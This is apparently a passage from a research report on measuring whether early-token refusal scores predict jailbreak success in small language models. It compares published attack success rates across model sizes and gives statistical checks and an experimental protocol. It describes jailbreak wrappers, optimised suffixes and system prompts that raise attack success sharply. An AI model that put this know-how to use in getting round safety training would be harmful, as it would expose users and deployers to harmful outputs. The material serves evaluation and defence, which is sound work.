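Pal reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 12 models of up to 671 billion parameters, using 400 plain requests and the same requests in published jailbreak templates. Success on wrapped requests fell steeply with size within both the Llama and Qwen families. Four of the models also appear in the survey by Wang and colleagues, where the trend runs the other way on human-written templates:

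| Model | Wang and colleagues, human-written templates | Pal, wrapped requests | Pal, after subtracting incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.9% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.4% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9% | 53.8% | 36.4% |

The last column is a stress test in which Pal makes the harsh assumption that the judge wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success. This nearly removes the difference between the two Qwen models, so the apparent effect of size below about 7 billion parameters may depend largely on how the judge treats incoherent replies. The gap between small and very large models remains, since Qwen2.5-72B stays at 11.2%. The two studies also used different goals, wrappers, judges and decoding rules.

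Pal's small models ran locally at reduced precision and the large ones ran on hosted services, so even the wider gap can't be attributed to size alone. Phi-3.5-mini is a clear exception to the trend. Attacks on it succeeded 25.4% of the time, about half the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, though this advantage also shrinks in the stress test.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used 94 questions and found attack success rates of 71% on Qwen3 1.7B and 63% on Gemma 3 1B, but 0% on the 4B version of each. It concludes that size alone doesn't explain safety, although the larger model was safer in both pairs. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success. With so few models, a correlation that strong could arise by chance (p = 0.12).

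Results for a single small model vary just as much. The success rate for Llama 3.2 3B was 0% in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, 30.8% in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, 53.8% in Pal's wrapped test and 94% in the keyword-labelled test by Rubenbauer and colleagues. A researcher therefore can't assume that a small model will produce a useful mix of successes and failures. The rates also don't measure whether a token score would work on the model.

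### Why a token score might behave differently

There are at least four reasons to expect the findings to differ for small models. Researchers have observed the behaviour behind each one in some models or have good grounds to expect it, but its effect on token scores in small models is still conjecture.

#### The model rarely refuses

The survey shows that many small models comply with most plain requests, which leaves few refusals to predict. This was true of the Mistral model, for which Luo and colleagues' harmfulness scores ranked outcomes at about chance.

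The relative position that Park and colleagues use shrinks towards zero as more attacks succeed, and its numerator shows how fast:

M_success − M_harmful = (1 − ASR) × (M_success − M_failed)

where ASR is the attack success rate and M_failed is the average margin of failed attacks. If successes and failures differ by 2 logits and 90% of attacks succeed, the numerator is only 0.2. An AUROC doesn't shrink in this way, but with 60 attempts it would depend on just six failures.

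The remaining failures may also have little to do with refusal. MobileLLaMA-1.4B gave harmful replies to 77.1% of plain requests but only 40.6% of requests inside human-written templates. After reading replies from this and similar models, Wang and colleagues concluded that the templates had distracted the models from the requests. A refusal lexicon doesn't include words that identify this kind of failure, so a compliance-refusal margin could give confused and compliant replies similar scores.

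#### The model agrees but can't help

Weak models also often give poor answers after agreeing to help, so empty jailbreaks are a larger concern in small models than in mid-sized ones. In several of the weaker families that Wang and colleagues tested, more than 30% of the three-word sequences in successful replies were repeats. For the Dolly models, the figure was about 80%. One TinyLlama model answered a harmful request by repeating a single sentence.

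In Pal's figures, the share of wrapped replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance fell with model size, from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 12.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.4% for the 72-billion one. Agreement between the automatic judge and a human checker, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and then 0.91. A token score could therefore look worse on a small model because the labels are less reliable, even if it predicted willingness to comply equally well.

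An opening refusal can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with direct preference optimisation often refused at first and then complied, though they don't report a rate.

#### The refusal has unfamiliar wording, or none

Model families differ in how they refuse. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Llama 3.2 3B usually refused explicitly, while Phi-3 3.8B often returned an empty reply. The paper attributes the empty replies to a safety gate that acts before the model generates any text. They could equally come from the chat template, the software, or a model that generated its end-of-text token first. Ordinary refusal lexicons don't include that token, so a margin based on words would miss such a refusal.

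Reasoning models add another difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one of them with 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all their reasoning about harmful requests began with "Okay, so I need to figure out", so the first word would be of little use in predicting whether they comply.

This evidence all shows differences between model families. Nobody has shown that wording becomes less predictable as models get smaller, and a small model with one stock refusal could be easier to score than a large model with many.

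#### The model runs at lower precision

People often compress small models so that they fit on a phone or laptop. Quantisation does this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes the parameters, which changes the logits.

Suppose the original model gives "I" a logit of 2.0 and "Sure" a logit of 1.9, and compression lowers the logit for "I" to 1.8. "Sure" is now the most probable token, so greedy decoding starts the reply with "Sure" instead of "I". If the logit for "Sure" had been −1.0, the same change would not have affected the first token. An AUROC would fall only if such changes reversed the ranking of some successful and failed attempts.

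Pal ran every model below 8 billion parameters at 4-bit precision and never ran the same model at two different precisions. Pal cites Chhabra and Khalili, who found that quantisation usually preserves refusal better than pruning, which removes parts of a model. Their finding suggests that the effect of quantisation may be mild, but it concerns whether models refuse, not the probabilities behind the refusal.

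### Compliance too rare to see in a few samples

Small models that almost always refuse pose the opposite problem. If a model complies with one prompt once in 1,000 replies and with another once in 100,000, five samples of each will almost certainly all be refusals, so they are unlikely to reveal the difference.

Researchers working with Qwen 3 4B, which is right at this report's size limit, have found a way to estimate such rates with less compute. They remove the refusal direction from a copy of the model, which makes the copy comply far more often, and then mix the two models' logits in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. They measure how often these intermediate models comply, starting where compliance is common. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the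 original's rate.

The test used harmful requests that had produced no compliance in 100 replies, and the task was to identify which would produce at least one compliant reply in 100,000. The method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

Estimates like these can rank prompts that a handful of samples would all label as refused, and a token score could then be tested against that ranking. The Qwen experiment didn't include this test. It also used requests without jailbreak wrappers, and the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold for other models. Judging errors can already produce an apparent compliance rate of one in 1,000, and they matter even more at the lower rates estimated here.

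### An experiment that would answer the question

The most direct test would use one model family at several sizes. Qwen2.5 is a reasonable choice because it has chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from the same generation. Pal's study sent the same requests to models of different sizes, as this test would, but it recorded no token scores and its decoding rules varied between models.

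Each model would receive the same 100 harmful goals, stated plainly and in five fixed wrappers. Optimised suffixes would need a separate test, because a search tailors them to a particular model. Sampling 16 replies to each prompt would produce 38,400 replies across the four models. The models should all run at the same precision and with the same decoding rule. Repeating the test on one model at 4 bits would measure the effect of compression separately.

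The researchers would build refusal and compliance lexicons for each model from prompts kept out of the test, and would also score every model with one shared lexicon. If the shared lexicon were inaccurate for the smallest model but that model's own lexicons were accurate, the difference would come from wording.

A judge would then rate each reply separately on whether the model was willing to help and whether the help was useful. People would need to check a sample of the ratings at every model size, since judges seem to make more mistakes on the weakest models. If the score predicted willingness equally well at all four sizes but predicted usefulness poorly at 0.5 billion parameters, that would point to the small model's limited ability. If it predicted neither at that size, even with the model's own lexicon, the signal would be weaker there.

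The researchers should calculate the AUROC for each combination of model and wrapper, since a pooled AUROC could be high just because the score differs between models. They would then need to repeat the whole experiment on a second model family, such as Llama or Gemma, before attributing the pattern to size rather than to one developer's training methods.

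## Which checks must a claimed correlation pass?

The checks depend on how much the researcher claims. The statement that "Sure" correlates with compliance could describe a single set of 60 replies, or it could mean that changing the word would change what the model does. The table lists the possible claims from weakest to strongest:

| Claim about a token score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It goes with compliance in one sample | An AUROC and its interval, using labels from whole replies |
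| It predicts new cases | Tokens, direction and cutoff fixed in advance, then a test on goals that played no part in choosing them |
| It adds to what the prompt or a keyword rule already shows | A comparison with those baselines on the same attempts |
| It transfers | Tests on attack families and models left out of development |
| Changing the token changes the outcome | An experiment that changes the token and keeps everything else the same |

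All five need labels from whole replies, because a keyword label can agree with a token score by definition.

A paired bootstrap can test whether a token score predicts compliance better than a baseline does. In the pooled results from Park and colleagues, the interval for the margin over the first five steps overlaps the one for the keyword baseline. The overlap doesn't settle which is better, because both scores were computed on the same replies and their errors may rise and fall together. For the bootstrap, the researcher draws replies at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that sample, subtracts the baseline's from the token score's, and repeats this several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences lies above zero, the token score is better than the baseline.

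A score can also add information without being better than the baseline on its own. To test for this, a researcher can fit a regression that includes both:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ × token score + β₂ × baseline + effect of the attack family

If β₁ is clearly different from zero, the token score contains information about compliance that the baseline and the attack family don't. Luo and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their harmfulness score, using the same goal's score before the attack as the baseline. β₁ was −0.54 with labels from Llama Guard and −0.35 with labels from Qwen3, and neither interval included zero.

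The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the score. In an earlier draft, Luo and colleagues estimated their outcome-trained classifier's advantage over a word-based one at 0.087, but they hadn't tuned the word-based classifier. Tuning it reduced the estimate to 0.077.

A token can affect what a model writes even if its probability doesn't predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Starting the model's response with a refusal such as "I can't" can change the rest of the response, but if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 on every prompt, that probability can't separate successful attacks from failed ones.

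### Searching the whole vocabulary

A researcher might compute an AUROC for every token in the vocabulary and report the highest. With 128,000 tokens and a 5% significance level, about 6,400 will look significant even if none of them predicts compliance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/128,000, or about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%. The price is high. With 27 successes and 73 failures, the AUROC of a useless token varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

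√((27 + 73 + 1) / (12 × 27 × 73)) = 0.065

A single token chosen in advance would need an AUROC of about 0.63 to pass at the 5% level. Under the Bonferroni threshold, a token would need about 0.83, so one with a true AUROC of 0.75 would usually fail. Without correction, the best of 128,000 tokens with no predictive value could reach nearly 0.8 by chance if they varied independently.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because tokens don't vary independently. "Sorry" and "sorry", for example, tend to rise and fall together. Permuting the labels gives a fairer threshold. The researcher shuffles the success and failure labels among the replies, searches all the tokens again and records the best AUROC. After 1,000 shuffles, the best token under the original labels has to exceed the 95th percentile of those recorded values. Shuffling within each attack family is better, because it preserves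 the differences in success rate between families.

Luo and colleagues applied this correction to the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On their 100 wrapped harmful requests, 266 heads had an outcome AUROC above 0.5, but only 22 passed. They did not report the AUROC of any single head, because the highest of 1,024 values means little with only 27 successes.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k of them, where k is the largest number for which

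p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

A false discovery rate correction with q = 0.05 aims to keep false hits to about 5% of the accepted results. Park and colleagues used one to test whether the relative position of successful attacks differed from zero in their 12 combinations of model and attack. They shuffled the success labels 10,000 times in each combination, and seven combinations remained significant after the correction. The same seven had p-values below 0.05 before it, so the correction made no difference with only 12 tests, but it would make a large difference in a search of a whole vocabulary.

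It is usually simpler to avoid the problem by searching one set of goals for promising tokens, writing down a short list with the expected direction of each token's correlation, and testing only that list on other goals. Researchers can then search the first set as much as they like without weakening the final test.

### Random tokens as a control

A lexicon can pass a significance test even if its words have no special connection with refusal. Park and colleagues found that the mean logits of their refusal and compliance words were almost perfectly correlated (0.979), because both follow the overall level of the logits. The average of the two means doesn't show which mean is higher, yet it had an AUROC of 0.594. Two lists of unrelated words might predict compliance about as well.

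*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a similar problem with probes that recognise parts of speech from a model's activations. A probe might do well because the activations represent grammar, or because it is flexible enough to memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may mostly be memorising.

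For a token score, the equivalent control is a pair of random lexicons:

1. For each real token, choose a random token with a similar average logit at the same position, measured on the development prompts. Exclude every token in the real lexicons.
2. Compute the score from the random lists with exactly the same formula.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real AUROC with the 1,000 random ones.

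The random token lists should match the real lexicon's average logit because common and rare tokens can behave differently. If the random lists typically had an AUROC of 0.70 and the real lexicon had 0.72, the refusal words would add little predictive power. If the researcher chose the real tokens by searching, the control should repeat that search with shuffled labels.

Park and colleagues tested five versions of their lexicon, all made up of refusal and compliance words. This shows whether the choice among such words matters, but they would need a random lexicon to find out whether using such words matters at all. Park and colleagues recommend that future audits also remove one token at a time, and remove digits and common opening words, to check whether a few fragments produce the whole result.

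Luo and colleagues ran a random control on their own method, and it changed how they described it. Their main score measures attention to three artificial tokens that they had optimised to respond differently to safe and harmful prompts. They replaced these with random vectors of the same size:

| Model | Attention, optimised | Attention, random | AUROC, optimised | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
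| Llama | 1.008 | 0.046 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Mistral | 2.054 | 0.124 | 0.964 | 0.906 |
| Qwen | 0.802 | 0.030 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

Optimisation increased attention at least sixteenfold, but it improved the separation of harmful from safe prompts by at most 0.06. On Llama, the random vectors did slightly better. Luo and colleagues therefore don't treat a strong response as evidence that the score is valid.

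Checks with shuffled labels or random tokens can both fail to reveal that a correlation follows from how the researcher built the quantities. Luo and colleagues computed two AUROCs for each attention head, one for harmful intent and one for outcome. Heads with higher intent AUROCs tended to have lower outcome AUROCs, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The researchers concluded that this pattern was mostly mechanical because simulations produced a similar one without any specialized heads. When simulated outcomes depended only on the heads' combined score, the correlation averaged −0.71. With another way of combining the heads, it averaged −0.82, and the range of simulated values included the observed one.

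### How many successes are enough?

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ successes and n₂ failures, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both score higher than a random failure, and Q₂ is the chance that one random success scores higher than two random failures. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

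Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.75. Then A² is 0.5625, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. With 27 successes and 73 failures, the top of the fraction is

0.1875 + 26 × 0.0375 + 72 × 0.0804 = 6.95

Dividing by 27 × 73 = 1,971 gives 0.00353, and the square root is 0.059. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.12. The same calculation for other samples gives:

| Successes | Failures | 95% margin |
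|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | ±0.33 |
| 27 | 73 | ±0.12 |
| 27 | 730 | ±0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | ±0.10 |
| 180 | 180 | ±0.05 |

The margin of error depends largely on how many examples there are of the rarer outcome. Adding hundreds of failures to 27 successes barely reduces it, so a researcher whose model nearly always refuses needs more successful jailbreaks, not just more prompts.

With three successes, the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.08, but an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the approximation has broken down. A bootstrap doesn't fix this, because every resample draws on the same three replies. Park and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for how far successful attacks lay from the harmful average in each combination. The narrowest of the 12, from 0.95 to 1.09, is for Llama under the multi-turn attack, where the only three successful replies happened to resemble each other. Park and colleagues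 treat intervals from so few successes as descriptive only.

Small samples also make it hard to show that a score works equally well against different attacks. Luo and colleagues simulated the usual test for differences between attack families, using data like theirs. When they reversed the score's relationship with success in one family, the test detected a difference about 16% of the time, no more often than when no difference existed. A non-significant result would therefore not have been evidence that the score worked equally well across families. They relied on the direction of the score's relationship with success, which was the same in all five families.

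### Attempts that share a goal

The Hanley-McNeil formula treats every attempt as independent. Jailbreak datasets rarely meet that condition, because researchers put the same goals into several wrappers and send them to several models.

Shared goals can also leak answers from the training data into the test. Suppose a researcher writes 100 goals in six versions each and puts a random 80% of the 600 prompts in the training set. The chance that a test prompt has no other version of its goal in training is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A classifier could then do well by learning which goals the model tends to answer. To prevent this, the researcher puts all versions of each goal in either the training set or the test set. Luo and colleagues did this in 25 repeated cross-validations of their outcome-trained classifier. When they shuffled the labels, its AUROC averaged 0.497 (standard deviation 0.072),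 close to the 0.5 expected without leakage.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) shows why the split matters. Park, Kim and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the compliance-refusal margin, attacked Llama-2-13B with 50 harmful requests under six system prompts. They trained a probe on the activations at the last input token to predict which of the 300 attempts succeeded, and its AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976. They balanced the five cross-validation folds by outcome but don't mention grouping them by request. If they didn't group them, nearly every test example had the same request in the training data, under another system prompt. The AUROC fell to 0.890 on a different collection of system prompts, and even that test appears to have used the same 50 requests.

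Wrappers and datasets need the same care. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin's probes lost 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUROC on datasets left out of training. As Luo and colleagues note, the same study found that 28% to 44% of the top features in its classifiers identified the dataset and not the meaning of the prompt. A token score can take a similar shortcut by recognising the wrapper. Three precautions limit this:

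- Compute the AUROC within each attack family, then average, so that the score gets no credit for ranking an easy family above a hard one.
- Leave each family out of token selection and training in turn, and test on that family.
- Put harmless requests in the same wrappers, to find out whether the score responds to the disguise alone, as it did in the early-stopping test.

Testing a filter only on harmful requests can also exaggerate its effect. When Luo and colleagues did so, the share of admitted requests that drew a harmful reply was 8.4 points higher with the harmfulness filter than with random blocking. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when they added an equal number of harmless requests in the same wrappers.

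#### Twenty-three results that count as two or three

Repeating a test on more models and attacks adds less evidence when the goals stay the same. Luo and colleagues report 23 outcome AUROCs for their harmfulness score. Nine come from three versions of the score on three target models, and 14 from seven stronger attacks labelled by two judges. Twenty-one of the 23 are below 0.5. With independent coin flips, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, but AUROCs measured on the same goals are not independent.

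They aren't independent, because all 23 draw on the same pool of 200 goals. The researchers measured the overlap with the design effect, which compares the actual variance of an estimate with the variance it would have if every result were independent:

design effect = actual variance / variance if independent

Theirs was 9.3, so the 23 results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones (23/9.3). Three coins all land the same way one time in four, so agreement among two or three results is weak evidence by itself.

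Luo and colleagues therefore used a clustered bootstrap instead of a test that counts results. To estimate the uncertainty realistically, it resamples whole goals and attack families, keeping everything in each one together. The pooled AUROC was 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422, so their finding still holds after the correction because the interval excludes the chance level of 0.5.

A design effect of D widens an interval by a factor of √D, which is about 3 when D is 9.3. But in another part of the same study, which used several versions of each prompt to test how well the score detected harm, the clustered intervals were slightly narrower than the ordinary ones. Researchers therefore have to compute the design effect for each dataset.

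### Repeating the test under ordinary changes

A correlation that disappears when the system prompt changes has little practical value. Published stability checks cover several such changes but have rarely been applied to token scores.

**System prompt.** Park, Kim and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, using the default set-up and five short personality descriptions. At least one description raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, while telling Llama-3.1-8B to be agreeable lowered another's from 54% to 2%. Everyday role prompts had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, the success rate was 14% by default, 4% when the model acted as a performance engineer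 and 64% as a philosophy tutor.

The size of these shifts depends on the requests. When Park, Kim and colleagues repeated the first attack on Llama-2-7B with requests from JailbreakBench, it failed every time under all six prompts. They measured success rates and activations, not token scores, so their results don't show whether a token score stays accurate when the system prompt changes. But with 50 requests, a 2% success rate is one success and a 58% rate is 29, so the system prompt alone can determine whether a researcher has enough successes to estimate an AUROC.

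**Temperature.** The default success rate of that attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. To check whether their scores were stable under sampling, Park and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation on Llama for three sets of prompts. This is the share of a score's variation that lies between prompts rather than between repeated samples of one prompt. It was between 0.90 and 0.94 for two scores taken from the path of the margin, so those scores were repeatable, but a repeatable score can still predict badly. The margin before the reply needs no such check because the model computes it before sampling.

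**Chat template and numerical noise.** Luo and colleagues sent 300 harmful prompts to Llama. With the ordinary chat template, 20.7% of the prompts drew a harmful reply. With the template adapted for their artificial tokens, but with the tokens left out, 15.7% did. Running the ordinary template with a different batch size, which should change only rounding, gave 21.7%. A difference of about one percentage point between two conditions may therefore be rounding error.

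A claimed correlation should hold when the model's numerical precision changes, which a researcher can test by scoring the same prompts at 16 and 4 bits per parameter. This is one of the most relevant checks for a small model on a phone, but neither Park and colleagues nor Park, Kim and colleagues varied the precision.

**Lexicon and scoring rule.** The five lexicons that Park and colleagues compared, one of which had only five entries, gave AUROCs between 0.960 and 0.971 before the reply. This is weak evidence that the choice of lexicon matters little, because the test used only 60 prompts to Llama, few of which succeeded. Changing the scoring rule sometimes had larger effects. Requiring refusal words to lead for two steps in a row instead of one barely changed the pooled AUROC of the first refusal-led step (0.784 to 0.791), but raised it from 0.629 to 0.719 for Gemma under optimised suffixes.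 Requiring three steps lowered the Gemma figure to 0.651. A researcher who tried all three rules and reported only the best would overstate the result for Gemma.

**Judge.** The AUROC of the same score was 0.734 with labels from the HarmBench classifier and 0.804 with labels from GPT-4o. Changing the judge therefore affected the pooled result more than changing the number of steps did. Keyword labels are a poor check on another judge's labels. Park, Kim and colleagues compared two judges with the majority view of three people on 100 replies. The keyword judge agreed with the people on 62 replies, and GPT-4 agreed on 92.

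**Calibration.** If a developer wants to read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of compliance, the score has to be calibrated, and AUROC can't establish that. One check is to fit

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

A calibrated score has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1 on the log-odds scale. Luo and colleagues found b = 0.545 when they tested how well their score estimated the probability that a request was harmful. If a were zero, a predicted probability of 0.9 would correspond to an actual probability of only about 0.77.

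Platt scaling corrects miscalibration by fitting two parameters on separate data and using them to adjust later predictions. On prompts like the training data, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009. On WildJailbreak, the error fell from 0.366 to 0.146, which is still large. On prompts translated out of English and back, the error rose from 0.041 to 0.171. A correction fitted on one kind of prompt can therefore worsen calibration on another kind where the score was already well calibrated, although it leaves the ranking unchanged.

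### A minimum protocol for one graphics card

This kind of study can run on one consumer graphics card. Park and colleagues used one with 24 gigabytes of memory and ran their main tests of four mid-sized models in about 58 minutes. Three of the models took about 12 minutes each to generate 240 replies of roughly 64 tokens, or three seconds per reply. At that speed, a 256-token reply takes about 12 seconds, so the 4,800 replies in the plan below, including the repeats in its last step, would take around 16 hours. A model with fewer than 4 billion parameters should be faster.

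1. **Write the plan first.** Fix the model version, chat template, system prompt, precision, scored position, formula and expected direction. State which claim the study will test.
2. **Build matched prompts.** Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench. Write each one plainly and in the same five published wrappers, which makes 1,200 prompts.
3. **Split by goal.** Use 40 harmful and 40 harmless goals for development and keep the other 120 for the test, with all versions of a goal on the same side.
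4. **Save the logits.** Record the full set of logits at the first position of the reply. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens at two bytes each, 1,200 prompts take up about 300 megabytes.
5. **Generate replies.** Produce one greedy reply to every prompt and five sampled replies to each of the 600 harmful prompts.
6. **Label whole replies.** Use two judges from different developers, and record refusal and usefulness separately. Have a person label at least 100 replies without seeing the scores or the judges' labels.
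7. **Choose the tokens.** Build the lexicons from the development goals only, then write them down before opening the test data.
8. **Run the main test.** Compute the outcome AUROC within each wrapper family, average the results and bootstrap by goal.
9. **Run the controls.** Compare the score with a word-based classifier, each family's success rate in the development data, 1,000 random lexicons and 1,000 sets of shuffled labels. Then rebuild the lexicons with each wrapper family left out and test on that family.
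10. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the 300 wrapped harmful test prompts with a different system prompt and again at 4-bit precision. Each repeat takes about an hour.

The development goals also serve as a pilot. If the model refuses or answers nearly all of them, the researcher should choose another model or other wrappers before using the test goals. If 30% of the 300 wrapped harmful test prompts succeed, that gives 90 successes and 210 failures. For a true AUROC of 0.75, the margin of error would be about 0.06 if the attempts were independent, and about 0.11 with a design effect of 3. Within one wrapper family, 18 successes and 42 failures would give a margin of about 0.14, so results for single families would be rough.

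Every prompt, score, reply and label should carry the identifier of its goal. Luo and colleagues found that their software had resumed interrupted runs by counting saved records, without checking which goals the records belonged to. After a short pilot, this error attached 240 replies and 320 scores to the wrong prompts, in five of 12 sets of results. When they regenerated those sets, one result became clearly different from chance and another stopped being so, but their conclusions stayed the same.

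This plan can support claims about prediction and added information for one model, and about transfer among five wrappers. A claim about small models in general needs more models, and a causal claim needs an experiment that changes the token. The published account should include:

- the exact model, template, system prompt, precision and decoding rule;
- the full lexicons, how the researcher chose them, and every other lexicon and formula tried;
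- the number of successes and failures for each wrapper, plain and wrapped;
- the AUROC for each wrapper as well as the average, in the direction fixed beforehand, with intervals clustered by goal;
- the results for each baseline, random lexicon and left-out wrapper family;
- the false-positive rate on harmless requests, plain and wrapped, at a stated cutoff;
- the agreement between the judges, and between each judge and the human labels;
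- the results under every changed condition, including those in which the correlation disappeared.
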